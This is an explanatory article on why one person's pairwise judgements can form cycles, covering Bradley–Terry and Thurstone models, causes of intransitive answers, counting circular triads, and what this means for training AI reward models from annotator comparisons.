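# Cyclic answers in one person's pairwise judgements, and what they mean for learning from comparisons

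## Pairwise comparison, transitivity and cycles

Pairwise comparison measures preference or perception by having a person look at items two at a time and pick one from each pair. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a statistical basis in 1927. Researchers have since used it to compare soft drinks, faces, wiring faults in aircraft and, more recently, the answers of AI systems. The person making the comparisons is called the assessor, or the annotator when the items are AI outputs.

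One person's choices often contradict one another. Someone may choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A, and no ranking of the three items fits all the answers in this cycle. This is awkward because most people who collect comparisons want to turn them into a ranking or a set of scores, and neither can represent a cycle.

### Why ask about pairs

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses a survey of 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics as a running example. The students had to spend a semester abroad as part of an international degree, and researchers asked them to compare six schools, in Barcelona, London, Milan, Paris, St. Gallen and Stockholm, two at a time. Between London and Paris, 186 students preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. A student might struggle to decide whether Milan deserves a six or a seven out of ten, but still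 know immediately that she prefers it to Stockholm.

Ratings need a scale, and people do not share one. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) points out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), scales can differ substantially even between carefully trained participants, and within one participant who repeats the experiment on another day. Pairwise comparisons need no scale. They also separate items that a rating would lump together, since a person who gives two drinks a "like" must still choose between them in a direct comparison.

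Asking for a full ranking avoids the scale but requires the assessor to keep every item in mind at once, which becomes unrealistic when there are many items or the differences are small. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017) faced both difficulties in *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data*, and their listeners also had no common vocabulary for what they were hearing. The items were twelve synthetic sounds, all derived from a motion recording of a cellist drawing the bow. For each pair, 46 listeners said which sound more strongly evoked human physical movement.

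Pairwise comparison has its own drawbacks. The answers are relative, so two assessors can make the same choices even if one likes every item and the other likes none. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which compared the two methods on computer-generated gestures, warns that "being 'better' is not always the same as being 'good'". The number of pairs also grows quickly. With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six schools, 66 for twelve sounds and 4,950 for a hundred items. Researchers therefore often use a sparse design, in which each assessor judges only some of the pairs, usually once each. For example, each of the 46 listeners heard 30 of the 66 pairs of sounds.

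In AI training, an annotator typically reads a prompt and two candidate responses from a language model and picks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that the main reason for using comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The preferred response may still be incorrect, because the annotator only judges whether it is better than the other. Some interfaces let the annotator mark how strongly she prefers it, but developers commonly reduce that mark to a win or loss before training.

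### Transitive and cyclic answers

When an assessor compares every pair among three items once, she makes three choices with two options each, so there are eight possible patterns of answers. Six of these patterns are transitive, which means that if she chose A over B and B over C, for example, she also chose A over C. Each transitive pattern matches one of the six possible rankings of the items, in this case A, B, C. The other two patterns are cycles. In one, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other she makes the opposite choice for each pair. Three items whose comparisons form a cycle are called a circular triad.

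Cycles can be longer, as when an assessor chooses A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. More generally, her answers are cyclic whenever no ranking fits all of them.

In the sound experiment, Crispino and colleagues found that 37 of the 46 listeners contradicted themselves at least once in their 30 answers.

A person can give cyclic answers without having a cyclic preference, meaning a stable preference that itself runs in a circle. For example, a listener with a firm ranking may lose concentration on one pair and produce a cycle by accident. By contrast, someone choosing between flats two at a time may always take the one that wins on more of three criteria: rent, size and commute. With the right mix of strengths and weaknesses among three flats, she will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and will do so again next week. Her preference is cyclic. One pass through the three pairs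 can produce the same record in both cases, so the record alone does not settle what the assessor prefers.

### Cycles within a person and cycles between people

The Marquis de Condorcet described a much better-known cycle in his eighteenth-century work on voting, one that arises without anyone contradicting themselves. Suppose three voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
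|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 put A above B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 put B above C, so B beats C by the same margin. But voters 2 and 3 put C above A, so the majorities form a Condorcet cycle even though each voter's ranking is transitive. The cycle comes from pooling the votes, and it would occur even if all three voters answered every question with perfect care.

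Pooling can also hide an individual's cycle. If one assessor answers in a cycle and two others both rank the items A, B, C, the majority on every pair agrees with A, B, C. In the Vienna data, the majorities on the 15 pairs give an order with no cycles: London, Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan, Stockholm. Any number of the 303 students could still have given cyclic answers.

### Choice as a matter of probability

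People do not always give the same answer when they see the same pair twice. Statisticians therefore describe an assessor's choice by a probability. P(A over B) is the share of occasions on which she would choose A if she could judge the pair many times, each time afresh. In Thurstone's model, the perceived worth of each item varies from moment to moment around an average, so the item with the lower average sometimes wins.

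The most common formula for these probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had arrived at the same model in 1929 while working on chess tournaments. It gives each item one score. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Equal scores give exactly one half, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding ten points to every item changes nothing, because only differences enter the formula. That suits data which never contained any absolute information.

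Once choices are probabilities, transitivity needs restating. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, works with one of the least demanding versions, weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ 1/2.

Strong stochastic transitivity starts from the same two conditions and asks for more:

P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

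Suppose an assessor chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. She meets the weak condition if she chooses A over C at least 50% of the time, the moderate condition if she does so at least 70% of the time (the smaller of the two figures), and the strong condition if she does so at least 80% of the time (the larger). Anyone who meets the strong condition also meets the other two.

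Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition relevant to cyclic preference. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that if "prefers A to B" means "chooses A at least half the time", the condition holds exactly when preference is transitive. An assessor who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time, violates the condition, and her preference is cyclic by this definition.

In the literature on AI training, the same notation often describes a population rather than one person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the probability as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. If we draw one of Condorcet's three voters at random, P(A over B) is 2/3, P(B over C) is 2/3 and P(A over C) is 1/3. These probabilities violate weak stochastic transitivity, although no voter's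 preferences are cyclic. A violation in pooled data is therefore no evidence that any individual has cyclic preferences.

### How a transitive model produces cycles

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, so an assessor who follows it has no cyclic preference. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. That sum is at least as large as either lead, and a larger lead means a higher probability of winning. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with probability 0.73, and A beats C with probability 0.88.

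She can still give cyclic answers. Suppose she answers each of the three pairs once, and that the answers are independent. The circle A over B, B over C, C over A needs two likely answers and one unlikely one, and its probability is

0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12 ≈ 0.064.

The opposite circle requires two upsets and one expected result, so its probability is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, or about 0.064 again. The probability of getting either circle is therefore about 0.13. Roughly one such assessor in eight will contradict herself on just three questions, even though the scores behind her answers are perfectly ordered.

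The chance of an accidental circle depends heavily on how far apart the items are. If all three scores are equal, every answer is a coin toss and two of the eight equally likely patterns are circles, so the chance is 25%. With scores of 6, 3 and 0, it falls below half a percent. Items that lie close together are one of the main reasons for choosing pairwise comparison, and they are also the most likely to produce accidental circles.

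The calculation treats the answers as independent, which is a simplification. Crispino and colleagues observe that conscientious assessors generally try to follow some logic across their answers, so one answer can influence the next. The calculation still shows that a circular triad by itself is compatible with a fully transitive preference.

### From comparisons to a reward model

AI developers apply the Bradley–Terry formula to text by training a reward model, which scores AI outputs. In the standard recipe Lambert describes, engineers add a small output layer to a language model so that it turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the reward. For each comparison in the data, they put the difference between the two responses' rewards into the formula, which gives the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice. The training loss is the negative logarithm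 of that probability, about 0.31 if the chosen response leads by one point and about 1.31 if it trails by one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, usually in a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Reinforcement learning then makes a second language model, the one users will talk to, more likely to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues warn that when this penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability from one response to another, and small errors in the scores can cause large changes in behaviour.

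The annotators' answers need not be transitive, and Lambert lists this among the places where practice departs from the theory behind reward models. A reward model gives each response to a given prompt a single number, so the scores always put the responses in order, possibly with ties. If an annotator has chosen A over B, B over C and C over A, at least one of her three answers must disagree with the scores, however long the training runs.

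## How one assessor comes to give cyclic answers

Statistical models of pairwise comparison often assume that each assessor has a latent ranking, a complete order of the items in her head that she reports with errors. The error rate, θ, is the chance that an answer contradicts this order. Many errors can't be detected from the answers. If her ranking is A, B, C and she picks B over A, her three answers fit the ranking B, A, C. If she picks C over B, they fit A, C, B. A single error produces a cycle only when it reverses A and C, the two items furthest apart in her ranking.

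Crispino and colleagues list reasons why assessors contradict themselves: inattention, uncertainty about what they prefer, confusion, typing mistakes, and a ranking that forms only during the session. A typing mistake is clearly an error in reporting a ranking, but an uncertain assessor may have no ranking to report. In that case, her contradictory answers are errors only in the model's terminology.

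### Slips and inattention

In a slip, the assessor knows which item she prefers but records the other, or her mind wanders and she records either one. Listeners in the sound experiment had many chances to slip, because they heard thirty pairs of unlabelled sounds in a row and marked the first or second sound of each pair on a chart.

An assessor can slip on any pair, however obvious, so the simplest error model of Crispino and colleagues gives every pair the same error probability θ. A slip on an obvious pair also creates the most cycles. Suppose an assessor compares ten items and answers all 45 pairs according to her ranking, except that she picks her lowest-ranked item over her highest-ranked one. Each of the eight items in between then forms a circular triad with those two, and correcting that one answer removes all eight cycles. Several cycles that share a single pair therefore suggest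 a slip, especially if she reverses that answer when asked again.

Researchers usually look for inattention with check questions. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 106 people judged pairs of AI responses, presented as text or as speech. The first pair contained a coherent response and a nonsensical one, and 12 people failed this check. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 108 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to help with each of 150 requests. Three extra items were instructions to give a number within a stated range, and 8 people failed at least one. These simple checks caught inattention in 7% to 11% of the paid online participants in each study.

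### Near-ties

When two items seem almost equally good, small changes in how the assessor perceives them can reverse her answer, as in Thurstone's model. Crispino and colleagues have a second error model for this case, in which the probability of a mistake, θ, is higher for items that are closer together. Cycles should then occur mainly among groups of three or more similar items, while answers about very different items should stay the same.

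*BayesMallows* (Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two error models gave very similar results on the sound data. Each listener gave 30 answers and never judged the same pair twice, so such data are of little use for telling slips from near-ties.

A more direct approach is to repeat the questions and measure test–retest agreement, the share of comparisons that an assessor answers the same way both times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Annotators compared two AI responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one response drew on personal information about the annotator, and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. Annotators could call either response "much better" or "slightly better", or answer "about the same". Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing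 their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The weaker preferences were less stable, as the near-tie explanation predicts. But the sample is small, and a gap of this size would appear about one time in six even if strength of preference made no difference. That figure is probably too low, because it treats the 75 comparisons as independent although only ten people made them. Near-ties also cannot explain all of the instability, since a quarter of the "much better" judgements did not hold up either.

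These figures give a rough estimate of θ. Two answers agree if both follow the latent ranking or both reverse it, so expected agreement is (1 − θ)² + θ². An error rate of 20% gives 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. The true rate of reversals was probably lower, because all 75 comparisons began with a definite preference and a second answer of "about the same" counted as disagreement even though the annotator had not switched sides. Some annotators may also have changed their minds over the three days.

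Broukhim and colleagues asked participants to rate both responses on a hidden scale from 1 to 100 and then to name the better one or declare a tie. When people declared a tie, their two ratings differed by only three or four points on average. When they named a winner, the average difference was 42 points for text and 28 for speech. Without the tie option, they would have had to choose between responses they had rated almost identically.

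### No settled preference, but a choice to make

Being unable to decide is different from finding two things equally good. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, retells a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither. He would happily have bought either if the shop had stocked only one. If he had found them equally good, he could have tossed a coin, and a small discount on one would have led him to choose it.

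An assessor who is required to choose between two items will do so even when they cannot compare them. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". Each forced answer may rest on whatever comes to mind, so the answers may not be consistent with each other. Cycles that arise this way should involve items that are hard to compare, though not necessarily similar, and should become rarer if the assessor is allowed to decline.

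Experimenters can offer a small bonus to distinguish indecision from indifference. In a design by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, people could commit immediately to either a lottery or a sum of money, with a slightly improved payout, or wait a week and choose between the original two. Someone who was merely indifferent would take one of the improved offers, so the experimenters inferred that anyone who waited was unable to compare the two options.

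In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested the effect of forcing people to choose. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but had different strengths. One participant in four won a headset, and one of their menus decided which. One group of 128 people had to choose from every menu. Another group of 154 could select "I'm not choosing now", which cost them 50p or £1 if they won and that menu decided the prize.

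Of the people who had to choose, 57% never contradicted themselves, compared with 71% of those who could defer. If the option to defer made no difference, a gap this large would arise less than 2% of the time. However, people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, the researchers simulated people choosing at random from the same menus and subtracted the share of them who were consistent, which was close to zero for the forced group and about 10% for the other. The corrected figures were 57% and 61%, so most of the original gap may reflect fewer answers.

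A personality questionnaire gave more specific evidence that indecision matters. Among the most indecisive third of participants, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. This comparison does not correct for fewer answers, though, and those who deferred had higher indecisiveness scores on average.

Sixteen of the 26 menus contained three or more headsets, so most of these choices were not pairwise comparisons. The *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"* (2022) reports the test closest to this subject. At the University of Alicante, 250 people chose between six lotteries in all 15 possible pairs. Every lottery paid €20 on average, but the risks differed. One paid €2, €16 or €50 with chances of 20%, 60% and 20%. Only 21% of the 100 people who had to choose avoided cycles altogether, compared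 with 27% of the 150 who could defer, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Within the second group, 38% of those who deferred at least once had no cycles, compared with 20% of those who never deferred. Costa-Gomes and colleagues caution that this difference is not an effect of the option to defer, because people chose for themselves whether to use it. Those who deferred also answered fewer pairs. On present evidence, an option to defer may reduce contradictions but is unlikely to remove most cyclic answers. Cycles were common in the lottery experiment, where about four in five forced choosers gave at least one. Someone choosing at random would avoid cycles on 15 pairs only about 2% of the time, so the forced choosers were not just guessing.

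A tie option is for people who find the items equal, while a deferral option is for people who cannot compare them. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) presents a laboratory experiment designed to tell these two cases apart. Participants could select more than one option.

Sometimes an assessor may have no preference at all. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators also answer without having an opinion. Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations in which people rated the responses of 21 language models from 1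 to 100.

The study compared scores that the same annotator gave to responses to nearly identical prompts, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, while the median annotator's own rate was 56%. Neither figure should be read as a rate of self-contradiction, because in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs the two responses were not identical, and the annotator may have had good reason to score them differently.

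A stricter filter left 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model. The ratings in these cases differed by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, 4 as measurement artefacts such as failing to read the response, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

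The 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases by their own judgement, based largely on whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They labelled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. An annotator who dragged the slider carelessly while rating a greeting would therefore have received the same label as one with no opinion.

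These are also ratings, which cannot form a cycle, so they are only indirect evidence about cycles. An annotator who rates a response 10 on one occasion and 100 on another could easily choose it in one comparison and reject it in the next.

### A criterion that shifts from pair to pair

An assessor can have a good reason for every answer and still produce a cycle, because each pair can draw her attention to a different quality. Suppose an annotator compares three responses to a medical question. Response A is obviously more accurate than B, so she picks A. Response B is kinder than C, which reads coldly, so she picks B. Response C makes its point in two lines while A takes a page, so she picks C.

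Such cycles should involve items with mixed strengths and weaknesses, and the assessor should be able to explain each choice. Asking for her reasons, or for separate judgements of accuracy, tone and length, would reveal the shift in which quality stands out to her. If the same quality stands out every time she sees the same pair, the cycle will recur and her preference is cyclic. If the quality that stands out depends on her mood or on what she has just read, the cycle may not recur the next day.

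The 14 PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues classified as constructed preferences fit this description. One annotator gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a rating of 87 one time and 54 the other. The annotator may have found the answer balanced on one reading and evasive on the other, though nobody asked them.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined the effect of wording, using the harm ratings from PluriHarms. They found seven pairs of similar requests and 673 cases in which one person had rated both requests in a pair. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of these cases (36%), but four of the seven pairs differed in substance, so a careful annotator should have rated those requests differently. The other three pairs are a better test of wording, because the researchers judged the two requests in each to be equivalent. In those pairs,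 the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

One researcher decided whether two requests were equivalent, which is again a matter of judgement. For the reactor requests, annotators as a group rated the first version 15 points higher than the second. Many of them evidently thought the wording affected the harm, and they may have been applying a single criterion throughout.

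The order in which responses are presented can also affect a choice. Broukhim and colleagues found that participants gave slightly higher ratings to whichever response came second, in both text and speech. In a comparison, an effect like this could decide between two responses of similar quality, and presenting the same pair in the opposite order would reveal it.

### An order worked out during the session

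Crispino and colleagues describe an assessor who starts without a clear ranking and discovers one as she goes. By the time she knows what she is listening for, she has judged several pairs on a different basis, and she cannot go back to change those answers. She may also have forgotten what she said. Sørensen and colleagues add that when data collection lasts a long time, people may change their minds.

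If an assessor's contradictions come mainly from learning, they should involve the early answers, and the later answers should agree with one another. If they come mainly from forgetting, they should become more common as the assessor has more to remember. Repeating a few early pairs at the end would help to distinguish the two causes, particularly if each assessor sees the pairs in a different order.

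The headset experiments support the learning explanation. Costa-Gomes and colleagues identified each participant's choices that did not fit the ranking that best explained the rest. Among people who had to choose, the odds of such a choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, or roughly 70% over the session. These participants received no new information during the session, so any learning came from thinking repeatedly about the same five headsets. People who could defer showed no clear trend. Leaving out everyone's first five choices narrowed the gap between the groups from 14 to 8 percentage points, which suggests that forced choosers made many of their extra mistakes while still making up their minds.

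Five headsets with printed descriptions are easier to remember than twelve abstract sounds, so forgetting may have played a larger part in the sound experiment.

### How much of it is inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items, so removing careless annotators would not eliminate all of these contradictions.

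PluriHarms supports their factual claims. Li and colleagues had already removed everyone who failed a check, so all the inconsistent ratings in the data come from the 100 people who passed. Their group average was also 92 for a few plainly harmful requests and 7 for a few plainly harmless ones.

But an annotator could pass all three checks without paying attention throughout. Someone whose mind wandered on one request in ten would still be attentive for all three about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the task typically took more than an hour. The checks rule out people who clicked at random from start to finish but are poor at detecting occasional lapses.

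Better evidence comes from comparing the three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent. Only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, compared with 24% for the pair about reactor safety and 22% for the pair about software security. The same people saw all these requests in random order, so lapses that produced arbitrary ratings should have affected the three pairs about equally. Such lapses therefore cannot explain most of the large differences on the technical requests. Hasty reading still might, because a glance is enough to see that a question about a banker's education is harmless, but not to judge a technical request.

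Ghafouri and colleagues also report that setting aside the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This figure needs care because it roughly matches the sum of two separate counts. In simulated panels of five, drawing only on the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only on the less consistent half changed it on 11.

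In this analysis, "inconsistent" also has a different meaning, describing annotators whose ratings varied widely among requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to how much their ratings varied overall. Li and colleagues chose requests to range from benign to dangerous, so an annotator who carefully separated the mild requests on a theme from the serious ones could count as inconsistent without contradicting herself.

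## How many cycles to expect, and why sparse designs both produce and hide them

The number of cycles in a person's answers depends on how often she makes errors and on the design, meaning which pairs she compares. An assessor who gets nine answers in ten right will probably produce a cycle in some designs and almost never in others. A cycle, or the absence of one, therefore means little until we know how many cycles an ordinary error rate would produce in the same design.

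### Counting circular triads

Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*, worked out how to count circular triads in a complete design, where the assessor compares every pair once. Their formula needs only the number of times each item wins:

*T* = C(*n*, 3) − Σ C(*sᵢ*, 2)

Here *T* is the number of circular triads, *n* is the number of items, and *sᵢ* is the number of times item *i* wins. C(*n*, 3) is the number of ways to pick three items out of *n*. C(*s*, 2) = *s*(*s* − 1)/2 is the number of ways to pick two out of *s*, and Σ is the sum of this over all the items.

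A proof in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) shows why each item's number of wins is enough to count the circular triads. Exactly one item beats both others in a transitive triad, while no item does in a circular triad because each wins once. An item with *s* wins beats both others in C(*s*, 2) triads, one for each pair of items it defeated. Summing C(*s*, 2) over all items therefore counts every transitive triad once, and the remaining triads are circular.

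Suppose a student ranks the six schools from the Vienna survey in the order London, Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan, Stockholm. Her answers to the 15 pairs follow that order, except that she picks Barcelona over London.

| School | Wins | Triads in which it beats both others |
|---|---|---|
| London | 4 | 6 |
| Paris | 4 | 6 |
| St. Gallen | 3 | 3 |
| Barcelona | 3 | 3 |
| Milan | 1 | 0 |
| Stockholm | 0 | 0 |
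| Total | 15 | 18 |

Six schools form 20 triads, so *T* is 20 − 18 = 2. Each of the two circular triads contains London, Barcelona and one of the two schools between them in her ranking, Paris or St. Gallen.

To compare *T* with the worst possible case, Kendall and Babington Smith defined a coefficient of consistence, ζ (zeta):

ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*max

The maximum number of circular triads, *T*max, is (*n*³ − *n*)/24 for an odd number of items and (*n*³ − 4*n*)/24 for an even number. It occurs when the items' win counts are as equal as possible. For six schools it is 8, which gives the student a coefficient of 0.75. The coefficient is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are *T*max of them.

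The coefficient is a poor measure of the number of errors. If the student's only error had been picking Stockholm over London, she would have had four circular triads and a coefficient of 0.5. If it had been picking Paris over London, her answers would have fitted a different ranking perfectly, with a coefficient of 1.

In a complete design, every longer cycle contains a circular triad, as Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) point out in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, so there is no need to search for longer cycles separately. Suppose an assessor chooses A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. Because the design is complete, she has also compared A with C. If she chose C, then A, B and C form a circular triad, and if she chose A, then A, C and D do. So if *T* is zero, some ranking fits all of an assessor's answers.

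The formula does not work if the assessor can declare ties, because ties add new kinds of contradiction. Kułakowski counts a triad as inconsistent if the assessor calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C, or if she calls A and B equal but places C between them. With four items, allowing ties raises the maximum number of inconsistent triads from two to all four. However, the pattern with two ties is unsurprising when differences are small, because A may be noticeably better than C even if B is too close to either one to tell apart.

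### The chance that a triad is circular

In a closed triad, the same assessor has compared all three pairs, so her answers can form a cycle. How often they do depends on how she makes errors. If she tosses a coin for every answer, the chance of a cycle is 1/4, as it was for three items with equal scores.

Now suppose that her ranking is A, B, C and that each answer has the same probability θ of being wrong, regardless of the pair. The circle A over B, B over C, C over A requires one error, on A and C, and two correct answers. The opposite circle requires two errors and one correct answer. Adding the two probabilities gives

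θ(1 − θ)² + θ²(1 − θ) = θ(1 − θ).

With an error rate of 10%, the two circles have probabilities of 0.081 and 0.009, so 9% of closed triads are circular on average.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance is again a sum of two products, one for each direction of the circle:

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) + P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C).

In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the two products were equal and added up to about 0.127. They are equal for any scores because the odds of A over B are exp(*a* − *b*), so dividing the first product by the second gives exp((*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*) + (*c* − *a*)). The scores cancel, leaving exp(0), which is 1.

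With a constant error rate θ, the circle that needs only one error is (1 − θ)/θ times as likely as the one that needs two, or nine times as likely when θ is 10%. If an assessor's other answers make her ranking clear, the direction of her circles is therefore a clue to how they arose. If slips are equally likely on every pair, most of her circles should contain only one error.

The number of circular triads also depends on which pairs the errors fall on. If twelve items have Bradley–Terry scores spaced 0.4 apart, an assessor who compares all 66 pairs will go against the order of the scores in about 19% of her answers and produce about 21 circular triads on average. If she instead had a 10% chance of error on every pair, she would produce about 20. She makes nearly twice as many errors in the first case, but most of them involve items close together in the order, with few other items between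 them to complete a circular triad.

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) prove that with equally spaced Bradley–Terry scores, the expected number of circular triads grows only in proportion to the number of items, while the total number of triads grows roughly with the cube of that number. With scores one point apart, 12 items give about 3.5 circular triads out of 220 (1.6%), and 24 items give about 8.4 out of 2,024 (0.4%).

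Pokharel and colleagues had three language models judge which of two households should get priority for housing, or which of two emergency patients should come first. The share of circular triads stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, a finding they contrast with the Bradley–Terry result. But the two results are not directly comparable. In the theoretical Bradley–Terry case, adding items extends the range of scores. Pokharel and colleagues instead drew their smaller sets at random from a single pool of real cases. A random triad from such a set is also a random triad from the pool, so the expected share would have stayed the same whatever process had produced the answers.

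The coefficient of consistence changes with the number of items, even when the share of circular triads does not. An assessor with a constant error rate of 10% can expect a coefficient of about 0.78 with six items, 0.72 with twelve and 0.65 with a hundred. This is because the maximum number of circular triads is 40% of all triads for six items but only about 25% for a hundred, so the same share of circular triads lowers the coefficient more. Coefficients from designs of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and the share of closed triads that are circular is a safer measure.

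### Thirty answers about twelve sounds

In the sound experiment, as Crispino and colleagues describe it, one of the twelve sounds reproduced the cellist's movement in full. The others changed or removed some of its features, for example by taking out variation in pitch or volume, or slowing the sound by 30% or 50%. After practising on three other sounds, each of the 46 listeners heard 30 of the 66 pairs, drawn at random for that listener. Listeners could ask to hear a pair again but had to choose one sound even when they found it difficult.

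The 37 listeners with contradictory answers make up 80% of the group, which sounds like a great deal of confusion. To see how much error it implies, we first need the number of closed triads. Twelve sounds form 220 triads. The chance that all three pairs of a given triad are among a listener's 30 is 30/66 × 29/65 × 28/64, or about 0.089. The expected number of closed triads is therefore

220 × (30 × 29 × 28)/(66 × 65 × 64) ≈ 19.5.

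With a constant error rate of 10%, 9% of these would be circular, or about 1.8 per listener. If circular triads occurred independently, a listener's chance of having at least one would be about 1 − exp(−1.76), or 83%.

| Error rate | Share of closed triads that are circular | Expected circular triads per listener | Approximate chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 0.9 | 60% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.8 | 83% |
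| 20% | 16% | 3.1 | 96% |
| 50% (coin tosses) | 25% | 4.9 | 99% |

An assessor who answers correctly nine times out of ten will therefore usually contradict herself somewhere in 30 answers. It is also very unlikely that all the listeners were guessing, because nine of the 46 were fully consistent, and the table shows that fewer than one guesser in a hundred would avoid a circular triad.

The figures in the last column are too high for the lower error rates, because triads share pairs. One error can produce several circles at once, so some assessors' answers tend to contain several circles and others none. With the six schools, a complete design has 20 closed triads, and an error rate of 10% makes 1.8 of them circular on average, almost exactly as in the sound experiment. If we again treat the triads as independent, the chance of at least one circle is about 83%. The true chance is 63%, because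 the answers contain no cycle only if they match one of the 720 possible rankings, and the probabilities of those 720 patterns add up to 37%.

The clustering is weaker in the sound experiment, where each answer belongs to about two closed triads rather than four. With an error rate of 10%, a rough calculation that follows each error separately gives about a 70% chance of at least one circular triad.

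In an incomplete design, a listener can also contradict herself without producing a circular triad. Suppose she chooses A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, and never hears A with C or B with D. No ranking fits her answers, but none of the four triads is closed, so counting circular triads misses the cycle. The formula based on wins does not apply to incomplete designs, because it assumes that every triad is closed.

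One way to check for cycles of any length is to repeatedly remove an item that has not lost to any remaining item. If every item can be removed, the order of removal is a ranking that fits all the answers. If the process stops early because every remaining item has lost to another remaining item, the answers contain a cycle.

Crispino and colleagues give an example with seven answers about five items, which we call A to E. The assessor prefers E to each of the other four, B to A, C to B and A to C. E has never lost, so we remove it first. D has lost only to E, so we remove it next. A, B and C have each lost to one of the other two, so we can't remove any of them. Four of the ten triads are closed, and the triad of A, B and C is circular.

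Longer cycles make up for at least part of the reduction from clustering, so an error rate of about 10% could plausibly explain the 80%. But the rate could be closer to 20%, as in the Bradley–Terry example above, if listeners made most of their errors on sounds they found similar. Some listeners may also have made many more errors than others. Estimating an error rate requires a model that uses all the answers, such as the one Crispino and colleagues fitted, not just the number of people with cycles.

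The lottery experiment at the University of Alicante had a complete design, which allows an exact calculation. If all the forced choosers made errors at the same constant rate, a rate of about 15% would produce the 79% of them who gave cyclic answers.

### When cycles have no chance to show

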